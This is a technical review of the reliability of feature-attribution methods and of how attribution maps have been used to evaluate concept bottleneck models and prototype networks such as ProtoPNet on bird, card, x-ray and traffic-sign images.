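For a bird with a fully black cap, both pixels are 0 and the score is 1. Turning either pixel white would lower the score to ½, so both matter. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives each pixel (0 − 0) × (−½) = 0, because it attributes only the difference in score between the image and the baseline, and an all-black image also scores 1. With a white baseline, each pixel gets (0 − 1) × (−½) = ½, and the two add up to the full score. A researcher who checked this predictor for locality with the usual black baseline would see no attribution on the cap and might blame the predictor.

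A better baseline does not remove the difficulty. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem shows that we cannot infer from a feature's score how the output would change if that feature changed by a moderate amount.

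Two functions of one variable show why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, completeness requires the score to equal f(2) − f(0). The function f(x) = |x − 1| − 1 is 0 at both points, so x scores zero, yet at x = 2 the output rises by one unit for every unit added to x. Conversely, in Sundararajan and colleagues' function, which rises and then stays flat, x scores 1 even though small changes to it have no effect. The gradient is zero there, which is the correct score for someone interested in small changes.

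Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any score and any behaviour near the input: some model combines the two. Suppose an auditor wants a rule that reads the score and flags models whose output responds to a watermark. If the rule flags every responsive model with a probability of at least 80%, it will flag some unresponsive models with at least that probability too. In general,

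specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of correct flags and specificity the guaranteed rate of correct clearances. Random guessing achieves equality. The theorem needs the class of models to be rich enough to contain simple piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks generally are, and the baseline to lie outside the range of changes in question.

This is a worst-case result, and attribution might be more reliable on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images. They used each feature's attribution score to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then checked the predictions by changing the feature and recording the output. Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close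 to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. The image experiments scored single pixels, whereas a check on "yellow wing" concerns a whole region, so attribution may work better there in practice, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

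Some inferences are still reliable. All these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and for a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer in any differentiable model. For larger changes, a researcher can query the model repeatedly, altering the feature each time. For example, the researcher may want to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output never changes faster than the input, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula shows that n random queries detect such a response with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ and raise no false alarms. Five queries therefore detect it at least 92% of the time. When ten features are varied together, a detection rate of about 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

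Correlated features create a different obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one largely duplicates another. If two features carry the same information, equally accurate networks may rely on either. A ranking that is faithful to each network therefore changes from one network to the next, while a ranking that stays the same must misdescribe some of them. Leaving the two features unordered avoids this conflict. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports a similar solution, which is to score correlated features as a group. It proves that individual scores fail even on very simple functions of one correlated group, while scores for whole groups can succeed.

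### Important in what sense?

Some disputes about whether a map is right are really about the word "important". Suppose a model must predict z, which is 0 or 1, from two measurements. The first is z plus a disturbance d, which is also 0 or 1 and independent of z. The second is the disturbance alone:

x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d

The model x₁ − x₂ is then exactly right every time.

| z | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
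|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the four cases are equally likely, learning that x₂ is 1 leaves z as uncertain as before. But a model can't always determine z without x₂, since x₁ = 1 occurs with both values of z. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. The gradient gives x₂ a weight of −1, as large as the weight of x₁, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives x₂ an attribution of −1 whenever d is 1.

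Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard that as a failure. They propose that a method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They list methods that break this rule, including gradients, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and one form of deletion test. Showing only the highest scores does not always solve the problem, according to *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), and with noisy data the best linear model may give a suppressor an arbitrarily large weight. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model corrects for age, and a doctor who sees "age" ranked highly may wrongly conclude that older people are more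 at risk.

Their criterion is about the data, though, and checking a built-in explanation requires one about the model. By the definition of faithfulness used so far, a method that gave x₂ a score of zero would misdescribe the formula x₁ − x₂. Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what it means for a model to "use a feature". If the disturbance itself changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the model's output stays the same, but if someone edits x₂ alone, the output changes. An attribution score does not show which of these two facts it reflects.

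The ambiguity affects locality too. A network may need to compare a wing with the background to judge whether the wing is yellow or only looks yellow in evening light. The background is then a suppressor, and a faithful map will highlight it.

A person can also read a model's weights exactly and still be wrong about what they mean. In the invented bird rule, the term −1.0 × red breast looks like evidence against the species, but it could equally correct for a yellow-wing score that tends to come out too high on reddish birds. Haufe and colleagues make this point about linear models in general.

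### Why deletion tests do not settle the matter

These arguments don't seem to apply to deletion tests, because the tests measure the model's output directly. For text, researchers often use two versions. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the output falls when they delete the words an explanation ranks highest. *Sufficiency* is how much it falls when they keep only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

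The altered inputs are unlike the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Binder and colleagues replaced regions with blurred ones to soften this effect, but they concede that the results are still partly implausible images and that a different replacement would give different measurements. Making the alterations small doesn't solve the problem, because they can miss a feature the model uses. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive and ignores x₂. For an input with x₁ = 2, slight noise never changes the output, so the measured effect of both features is zero. Noise strong enough to push x₁ below zero shows that only x₁ matters, but it also produces points that are less likely to resemble real data.

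The criteria can also contradict each other. For example, a model might rate the phrase "great, superb acting" by outputting 0 if both "great" and "superb" are missing, 0.6 if at least one of them is present, and 1.0 if "acting" is present as well.

| Word selected | Output from that word alone | Output without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
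| great | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| acting | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency favours "great" and comprehensiveness favours "acting", and both numbers are correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals can occur between any two of three established criteria. The third, *infidelity*, is the average squared error in predicting changes in the output from the attribution scores.

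According to that paper, more careful measurement would not remove the disagreement, because "faithful" does not specify which inputs to alter, what counts as a good response or how to combine the results. These choices have to be made according to the explanation's intended use. The paper's test case is the notice that an American lender must send when it refuses credit. The legal rules and the purpose of the notice justify some of the choices but leave others unresolved. A researcher who reports that an attribution map is faithful to a concept predictor would likewise have to specify the changes to the photograph whose effects the map is supposed to predict.

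An explanation can also be built to score well on an evaluation metric. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) searched directly for word rankings that maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. Their procedure builds a ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On a sentiment classifier for film reviews, the rankings it found scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP, 0.481 for Integrated Gradients and 0.006 for random rankings.

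Zhou and Shah do not see this as a fault. They recommend the search as an explanation method because they found no strong evidence that it exploited quirks of the model, and its explanations performed competitively on tests with known answers. That seems reasonable, but once someone has chosen an explanation for its deletion score, a high score is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. Zhou and Shah describe definitions and evaluations as two sides of the same coin, and note that anyone can construct a metric that ranks a given method first. For instance, occlusion defines a word's importance as the effect of deleting it, so it is provably the best possible method on a metric that correlates importance scores with the effect of deleting one word at a time.

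### Scoring explanations without ground truth

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure, AXE, that rates an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output on real data. It needs neither a reference explanation nor altered inputs. For each case, AXE takes the n features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the k cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for these neighbours. The score is the share of predictions that are correct. If the top-ranked features have nothing to do with the output, the neighbours' outputs will be mixed and the predictions will be poor.

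AXE was tested on models built to deceive LIME or SHAP. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but behaved differently on artificial inputs so that LIME or SHAP would name a harmless feature instead. Across ten such models for credit and criminal justice, explanations that named the protected attribute had AXE scores between 0.955 and 1.000, and those that named the harmless feature scored between 0.680 and 0.765, so AXE ranked the true explanation first every time. Two metrics that disturb the inputs and measure the effect on the output failed in half of the comparisons, because the models had been designed to mislead methods that work this way.

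The result depends on assumptions that may not hold for a bird classifier. Rawal and colleagues restrict AXE to tabular data and models with yes-or-no outputs. Similarity on a few columns of a table has a clear meaning, but similarity on a few pixels does not, because the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and a branch in another.

AXE also judges a feature's importance by how well it predicts the model's output. In the suppressor example, x₂ alone gives no information about the output of x₁ − x₂, so an explanation that ranks x₂ first would do no better than chance when n is 1, even though the model needs x₂ to work. The tests on deceptive models did not reveal this difference between importance and predictiveness, because the attribute that determined the models' output also best predicted it.

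Relying on real data also prevents AXE from distinguishing between features that always occur together. Suppose every yellow-winged bird in a table of bird attributes has a black cap, and no other bird does. Choosing neighbours by cap colour will then give the same birds as choosing them by wing colour. AXE will give equal scores to an explanation that names the cap and one that names the wing, whichever of the two the model uses. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher needs a bird with a yellow wing and no black cap. The dataset has no such bird, so someone would have to make one up.

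## What did attribution maps show about concept bottleneck models?

In 2021 Margeloiu and colleagues made attribution maps for the concept scores of bird classifiers and found that the map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Later studies of concept models routinely cite this result, so it matters how much it depends on the maps.

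### The bird maps

Margeloiu and colleagues used the same bird photographs and knee x-rays as Koh and colleagues. They applied the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to a jointly trained model and an independently trained one to find which pixels mattered for a bird concept. They chose training photographs on which both models predicted the displayed concepts correctly, so a wrong prediction cannot explain an odd map.

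"Wing pattern" is a set of yes-or-no concepts for solid, spotted and striped wings. Margeloiu and colleagues drew an Integrated Gradients map for each concept, with random noise as the baseline, and averaged the maps. In both models, the highlights spread over the entire bird. For "leg colour", no method highlighted the leg in either model. The maps for "bill shape" also focused on areas outside the bill.

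These are a few example pictures, all of birds, unsupported by any measurement. Margeloiu and colleagues mention that the same technique could check whether a tibia concept depends on the tibia in an x-ray, but they include no x-ray maps. They also wrote that existing saliency methods may be "ill-equipped to study attribution for concept bottlenecks". The agreement between the methods does little to remove that doubt, because they all use the same gradients.

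Margeloiu and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to the step from concepts to species, to see whether each model gave the concepts the same importance as a predictor that receives the true concepts does. The match (R², where 1 is perfect) was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They took this as a sign that the models use concepts as proxies for the species. But bird concepts are strongly correlated, so equally accurate predictors can weight them differently, and a low match is weak evidence for that conclusion.

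### A test that needs no map

The paper's other main experiment used the x-rays. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models with one concept in the bottleneck instead of ten and measured the root-mean-square error of the predicted arthritis grade. For comparison, they trained a predictor that received the true value of the same concept.

| Input to the grade predictor | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
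|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Scores from an independent model | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Scores from a sequential model | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Scores from a joint model | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |

With one concept, the independent and sequential models did about as well as a predictor given the concept's true value, as they should if their scores carry the concept and little else. The joint models did much better. For the tenth concept, the joint model's error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the predictor given the true value. A joint model with one concept was almost as accurate as a joint model with ten. Since the joint model predicted the grade better than the true concept could, its score must have contained other information about the grade.

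This leakage is possible because the score is a continuous number, while the annotation takes only a few values. If the annotation for bone spurs is 2, a jointly trained network can output 1.9 for a mildly arthritic knee and 2.1 for a badly arthritic one. This adds almost nothing to the concept error, and the next network can use the difference to predict the grade. The size of the effect depends on how heavily the training objective weights the concepts (λ was 1 for the x-rays).

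This is the strongest result in the paper, but it concerns what a score contains and doesn't show which pixels the score came from. It also doesn't explain the bird maps, because independent training produced no comparable leakage on the x-rays, yet the independent bird model's maps also covered the whole bird.

### Why the maps might be right about the birds

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bird experiment with layer-wise relevance propagation. In all four trained models, the relevance for a concept generally spread over the bird, and the eyes stood out most often. Concepts with similar scores, such as a brown crown and pointed wings, had similar maps, which suggests that the networks used the same features for both.

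Furby and colleagues then measured how far the most relevant pixel lay from the annotated body part. In images 299 pixels wide, the average distance was around 100 pixels with relevance propagation and about a third more with Integrated Gradients. A random pixel in such an image lies on average 114 pixels from the centre and further from any other point, so neither result is much better than chance. They present the distance as a way to rank attribution methods, but this is circular, because a shorter distance indicates a better method only if the network uses the annotated part, and their own maps suggest that it doesn't.

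Each of the models Furby and colleagues tested uses a single linear layer to predict species from concepts, so relevance propagation gives the exact contribution of each concept. For one Baltimore oriole, 38 concepts contributed, and white upperparts contributed the most, at 6.0%. In two of the four models, absent concepts often counted in favour of the predicted species and present ones against it. Furby and colleagues did not explain this, but it must be a property of the models rather than of the attribution method.

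The researchers suspected that the maps were spread out because all birds of a species shared the same attribute labels. Male and female mallards, for instance, have identical labels although they look different. A network trained on such labels could recognise the species from any part of the bird and then predict that species' usual attributes.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, tested this explanation without attribution maps. They built a concept model in which each feature depends only on a 33 × 33 pixel patch and each concept score comes from the best-matching patch, so a score can be traced to the exact patch that produced it. With species-level labels, that patch was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With the original labels for each photograph, it was near the correct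 part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts. Training on species-level labels had evidently led the model to use the head as a stand-in for the rest of the bird, which fits the prominence of the eyes in the relevance maps.

The two kinds of label also agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a concept predictor can score well above 82% on species-level labels only by predicting what is typical of the species, whether or not it is visible in the image. Some of the disagreement comes from careless annotation, since one person labelled each photograph, but the standard models score 95% or more on the species-level labels.

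This makes it likely, but not certain, that the 2021 maps were broadly right. The patch model shows what is enough to predict the labels, but a network that sees the whole photograph may rely on a different shortcut. Labeling each photograph separately did not fully solve the problem. The winning patch was still near the correct part for only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

### Playing cards

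If the labels are at fault, better labels should improve the maps. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested this with artificial pictures of three playing cards on varied backgrounds. The concepts were the cards, and the class to predict was the type of hand in three-card poker. Each version of the dataset had 10,000 images. One used cards drawn at random from all 52, and another used varied combinations but balanced the types of hand.

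In both versions, relevance propagation put most of the positive relevance on the correct card. For most concepts the share was between 70 and 80%, compared with 33% for an even spread over the three cards. An ordinary network of the same architecture, trained on the hands without concept labels, had shares of around 30 to 40%. These shares exclude any relevance that fell on the background.

A high share is evidence for the model and the attribution method together, since the map would normally miss the card if the network ignored it or if the method misdescribed the network. When the cards are dealt at random, the model can also be checked without the maps. The other two cards give practically no information about whether the King of Hearts is present, so a network can detect the king only from its own card. The concept predictors were right 99.9% of the time, compared with 94% for always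 predicting "absent", so they must have used the correct card. Relevance propagation could therefore be tested against a known answer, and it passed. The ordinary network serves as a control because it shows that the method doesn't automatically favour the right card.

This coarse test shows that the method can pick out one of three flat, distinct cards with a fairly simple network, but not whether it can separate a bird's wing from its back. Integrated Gradients with added noise also located the cards well in most examples, though one version highlighted the wrong card for the King of Hearts.

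### Concepts that always appear together

Furby and colleagues made a third version of the dataset in which each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, just as each bird species has a fixed list of concepts. The concept predictors were again almost perfectly accurate, but most of the maps failed. The exceptions were the Four of Clubs, the Four of Spades and, less convincingly, the Five of Clubs.

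| Hand | Cards | Cards found in no other hand |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ | 2♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ | none |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ | none |
| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ | 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ | 5♣ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ | none |

The Two and the Four of Hearts never appear apart, so their labels are identical in every image. A network that looks at the Two to predict both cards makes no errors in training, and neither does one that confuses them completely. The labels therefore cannot teach it which picture belongs to which name. If the map for "Four of Hearts" highlights the Two, it may be a correct description of what the network learned. (Furby and colleagues say that the Three of Hearts always appears with these two as well, but their own list also puts it in the straight.)

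Most of the other cards do have their own pattern of labels, but many of their maps failed too. The table suggests this is because a network can recognise a pair from the Five of Clubs alone, and then predict the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts without using the parts of the image that show them. The maps fit this explanation, since the relevance for both cards fell on the Five of Clubs. It also explains why the Five of Clubs itself got a high share of relevance, a result that Furby and colleagues rightly discount.

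The Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades are the only cards that never share a hand with such a giveaway card, and they are also the only two that the maps located convincingly. This match was noticed after the fact and involves only eleven cards, but it would be a strange coincidence if relevance propagation were simply failing. The maps seem to have gone wrong where the labels allowed a shortcut, so the fault is more likely in what the networks learned than in relevance propagation.

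### Chest x-rays

The results on real medical images are much harder to interpret. Furby and colleagues trained concept models on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays, using thirteen findings, such as fractures and enlarged hearts, as concepts. They made the maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, and compared them with outlines drawn by radiologists. For every finding, on average less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline.

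The model, the labels or the map could have caused this result. The concept predictors were right only about 75% of the time. Software had extracted the training labels from written reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain findings as present. They chose the attribution method because an earlier benchmark had ranked Grad-CAM methods highest on this dataset. But that benchmark also supplied the radiologists' outlines, and a map that matches them is plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. The result can't be compared with the 70 to 80% for the cards, because here the calculation covers the whole image.

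Comparing two sets of labels is more informative. When Furby and colleagues kept only x-rays with the same fixed combination of findings, the maps for all the findings in an x-ray looked much alike, but they differed when the combinations varied. Yet the models with fixed combinations had a higher share of attribution inside the outline for some findings, such as lung opacity. A network that uses one region for everything scores well on this measure whenever a finding happens to lie in that region, as with the Five of Clubs.

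### Have newer tests checked the maps first?

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, scored the bird maps by centring a 90 × 90 pixel window on the peak of each concept's map and counting how often it contained the annotated body part. Standard concept models scored between 11.7 and 26.2%, depending on the network. The paper's own model, ProtoCBM, predicts concepts from prototypes and scored between 42.4 and 70.5%. But the paper used a variant of Grad-CAM for the older models, chosen "because it has the best performance", and built-in heatmaps for ProtoCBM, so some of the gap may come from the difference between the two kinds of map. An intervention did support one of the older models' maps, since removing a bird's head barely lowered the model's score for "grey forehead".

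At least four groups used attribution maps to score concept models in 2025 and 2026. None first measured how often the maps are wrong on a network whose mechanism is known. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) came closest to checking the maps themselves in *CBM-Bench*, because they repeated their test with three attribution methods. They measured the share of positive attribution that fell inside the annotated region for six types of concept model. The table gives the bird results for the standard model and for MCBM, a variant that restricts the information passing through the bottleneck.

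| Attribution method | Standard model | MCBM | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.280 | 0.260 | 0.260 to 0.403 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.652 | 0.525 | 0.525 to 0.684 |
| Input × gradient | 0.219 | 0.293 | 0.219 to 0.293 |

The standard model's score varies far more across attribution methods than scores vary across models under any one method. The method also affects the ranking, since MCBM comes last with Grad-CAM but ties for first with input × gradient. Alshami and colleagues conclude that concept models locate their concepts poorly whichever method is used, and scores on their two other datasets are low throughout. But those datasets label smaller parts, and a map spread evenly over the image would score exactly the fraction of the image that the part covers, so a low score should be compared with that fraction before it counts against a model. The models also did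 poorly on their separate test with edited attributes, which uses no maps. That result makes the conclusion more credible than the map scores alone would.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *SL-CBM* that saliency methods often lack faithfulness. They still use Grad-CAM maps for the rival models and built-in maps for their own, so their comparison has the same weakness as that of Huang and colleagues.

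Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* by using Grad-CAM for every model, with a version of the 2024 score. On the birds, a sequentially trained standard model scored 56.2% and ProtoCBM scored 27.6%, reversing the earlier order. Both the underlying network and the map had changed, so it is unclear which caused the reversal. Because the order can reverse, the score can't yet be treated as a stable property of a type of model.

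Yan and colleagues' own model, EA-CBM, scored 98.4%. It computes each concept score as the average of an evidence map, and training pushes that map towards the annotated region. For this design, the Grad-CAM map is the positive part of the evidence map, apart from a constant, so the test measures how well the training worked. Without the region training, the score was 17.8%, although the model predicted the concepts about equally well. The map is exact for the last step, from the grid of features to the concept score. But Yan and colleagues point out that a feature at one location may encode information from elsewhere in the image, so they also trained and tested the model by removing regions.

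*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest warning about training a model towards its own test. Part of the training objective is the Grad-CAM formula without its final step, and the paper then uses Grad-CAM to evaluate the model. On photographs of animals, the map covered the right point for 82% of concepts, compared with 57% for an earlier model. Jeon, Lee and colleagues also blacked out the region where each concept appeared, as a check that does not use maps. The concept scores kept 88% of their value, compared with 94% for the earlier model, so the new model relied on the region only slightly more, even though its maps were much better.

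## What did attribution maps show about prototype networks?

ProtoPNet explains a prediction with pairs of pictures, marking a rectangle in the new photograph and another in a training photograph to show that "this looks like that". If a pair is correct, a user learns where the network found the match and what the match was based on. Researchers have used attribution maps to check the location, but the main evidence about the resemblance comes from experiments that don't require maps.

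### How ProtoPNet draws a match

Chen and colleagues draw the rectangle from the heatmap, which enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph, 224 × 224 pixels, by interpolating between the scores. The software selects the pixels in the top 5% and crops the photograph to the smallest rectangle that contains them. It applies the same steps to the training photograph the prototype came from to produce the other half of the pair. The classifier uses only the highest of the 49 scores, so the position of that score affects the rectangle but not the prediction.

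Since 224 / 7 = 32, each cell becomes a block of 32 × 32 pixels. The cell in the third row and fourth column, for example, becomes the block from pixel 65 to 96 down and from 97 to 128 across, with edges softened by the interpolation. But the cell's score depends on more than those 1,024 pixels, because each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below. After many layers, a cell contains information from a much larger area, its *receptive field*, which may be the whole photograph. A cell can score highly because of a beak 80 pixels away, and the software will still draw the rectangle around the branch at the cell's position. ProtoPNet's code calculates the size of the receptive field, but Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that it never uses the result.

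### A yellow square on stop signs

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) examined the heatmaps of a ProtoPNet with a known fault. They trained it on traffic-sign photographs after adding a yellow square, resembling a sticky note, to every stop sign. In test photographs, the model recognised every stop sign with the square but only 6.5% of those without it, so it relied on the square. Yet none of the heatmaps for its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, although two seemed to cover part of it.

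Removing those two prototypes cut accuracy on signs with the square from 100% to 21.6%, but the remaining prototypes must respond to the square too. When Gautam and colleagues retrained the final layer to reweight them, accuracy rose to 88.8% on signs with the square but stayed at 38.2% on clean signs, which differ only in lacking the square.

A second experiment gave the same result. Gautam and colleagues put the square on 15% of the stop signs and labelled those signs as speed limits. According to the heatmaps, only one speed-limit prototype had picked up the square. Removing that prototype raised the model's accuracy on stop signs with the square from 1.0% to 6.5%, and retraining the final layer lowered it to 2.5%. Both experiments show, without relying on an attribution map, that the heatmaps were wrong about which prototypes used the square.

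Gautam and colleagues proposed to replace the heatmap with *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. PRP starts from the similarity score and assigns all of it to the winning cell. It then divides the score among the cell's channels, the numbers that describe the cell in the latent space:

share of channel c = score × γ_c / (sum of γ over all channels), where γ_c = 1 / (d_c² + ε)

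Here d_c is the difference between the cell and the prototype in channel c, and ε is a small constant. If a cell had only two channels, differing from the prototype by 0.1 and 0.3, their γ values would be about 100 and 11, and the first channel would get 90% of the score. Rules like those described earlier then carry the relevance back through the network to the pixels. Unlike enlargement, PRP therefore uses the network's weights. But its rule for dividing the score is one of many possible rules and, as Bach and colleagues warned, such a rule can still give an unrealistic explanation.

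In the experiment with relabelled signs, PRP highlighted the square for almost all the speed-limit prototypes, as the retraining result suggested it should. This is a small but real success for an attribution method tested against independent evidence. Another of the paper's examples is less convincing. In a photograph of a horse, the ordinary heatmap covered a corner containing both grass and a photographer's watermark, while PRP singled out the watermark. Earlier researchers had also found that a horse classifier relied on this watermark, but they had used relevance propagation too, so their finding is not independent evidence.

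Gautam and colleagues also started from a random image and copied the pixels of a stop sign into it in the order each map ranked them. The similarity scores rose faster with PRP's order than with the heatmap's. But for two of the ten prototypes, even the random image had a high similarity score, so the test provides little evidence about the maps for those two.

### Deleting the highlighted pixels

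Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured the problem on two kinds of model, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, a shorter version of their paper discussed earlier. ProtoTree passes an image down a decision tree, choosing a branch at each step by how strongly a prototype is present. Its software discards every cell except the winning one before enlarging the map.

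For each prototype, they blacked out the pixels that a map ranked highest, in steps of 0.1% up to 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels. At each step they recorded how much of the original similarity score remained in the winning cell. They kept the deleted area small because networks can behave unexpectedly on heavily altered images. The table gives the average share that remained for patches of test photographs, with ResNet50 as the underlying network throughout. A lower number means the map was better at finding pixels that mattered.

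| Model and photographs | Heatmap | SmoothGrad × input | PRP | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

The heatmap did worse than both attribution methods in every row, and for ProtoTree it was only slightly better than a random map. For ProtoPNet on birds, the gap was small compared with the variation between patches (a standard deviation of about 0.28). Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest the gap was small because they cropped those photographs to the bird, which makes it harder for any map to miss the important pixels.

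This comparison applies the same test to every map, so it doesn't require SmoothGrad or PRP to be correct, but it does assume that blacking out pixels is a fair way to find out which ones matter to the network. Scattered black dots might disturb a network wherever they fall, but the dots placed using the random map were also scattered, and they lowered the score by only 2 to 7% on average. That control is imperfect for ProtoTree because its bird photographs were uncropped, so more of the random dots will have landed on the background.

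The 2% limit also suits ProtoPNet better than ProtoTree. Xu-Darme and colleagues continued the deletion to 10% of the image, using PRP on the prototypes' own training photographs. ProtoPNet's scores fell below a fifth of their original value before 2% of the pixels were deleted, while ProtoTree's took until about 7%. ProtoTree's prototypes seem to depend on larger regions, so a 2% deletion can show that a map has found some of the important pixels, but not that it has found most of them.

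### Did the models look more biased than they were?

The heatmaps often fell on the background, which suggested that the models were using branches or sky to identify birds. Xu-Darme and colleagues took the highest-ranked 2% of pixels in each map and counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5% of it lay inside the annotated outline of the bird. The table shows the share of irrelevant patches in test photographs.

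| Model and underlying network | Heatmap | SmoothGrad × input | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 8.8% | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG19 | 23.3% | 19.9% | 16.6% |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 51.9% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

They concluded that the heatmaps create "a false sense of model bias", especially for ProtoTree. This conclusion needs more support than the one about the drawing. The deletion test shows that the heatmap's pixels matter less than PRP's. Inferring that the model ignores the background also requires assuming that the pixels PRP leaves out don't matter, which the test did not check. In the ProtoTree bird model, an average of 65% of the similarity score remained as PRP's pixels were deleted, so other parts of the photograph, possibly including the background, may account for much of it. The two replacement methods also disagree, since SmoothGrad gives almost 30 times as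 many irrelevant patches as PRP.

Xu-Darme and colleagues are more careful when they describe a single example. In the heatmap, ProtoTree appears to compare tree branches, but they say it is "actually also taking the bird into account". This wording leaves open whether it also uses the branches.

In the stop-sign experiments, the more detailed map revealed a bias that the heatmap did not show, and retraining the final layer confirmed it. Here, an apparent bias disappeared in the more detailed maps, but no comparable experiment confirms that the bias was absent. Changing the background and measuring the similarity score again could test this.

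Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe drawing prototypes as a post-hoc step separate from the model. They chose PRP for three prototype networks, partly because of Xu-Darme and colleagues' comparison, although that comparison had included only one of the three, ProtoPNet. They also adapted a test from a spatial misalignment benchmark. The test adds noise to the pixels outside the highlighted box and measures whether the similarity score changes. If the box contains everything the prototype responds to, the score should stay almost the same.

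### What counts as similar

Even if the rectangle is correctly placed on the bird's head, the user has to assume that the network matched the two heads for reasons a person would recognise. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by altering photographs in ways that people barely notice.

In one experiment, researchers took a photograph in which ProtoPNet had matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. They then searched for a slight change to the pixels, at most about 3% of the brightness range, that would make the network match the prototype to somewhere else, such as the stomach. For 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes. They moved at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for another. Training the networks to resist such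 changes reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

Someone has to design that kind of noise, and ordinary image classifiers are vulnerable to it too, so the result may have little bearing on everyday photographs. In the other, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of half the bird species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if a dataset came from several sources, and trained ProtoPNets on the mixture. Accuracy was 80 to 82% on test photographs compressed in the same pattern but only 45 to 50% on the originals. In their examples, removing the compression also sharply lowered the similarity scores, though the pictures look nearly the same to a person.

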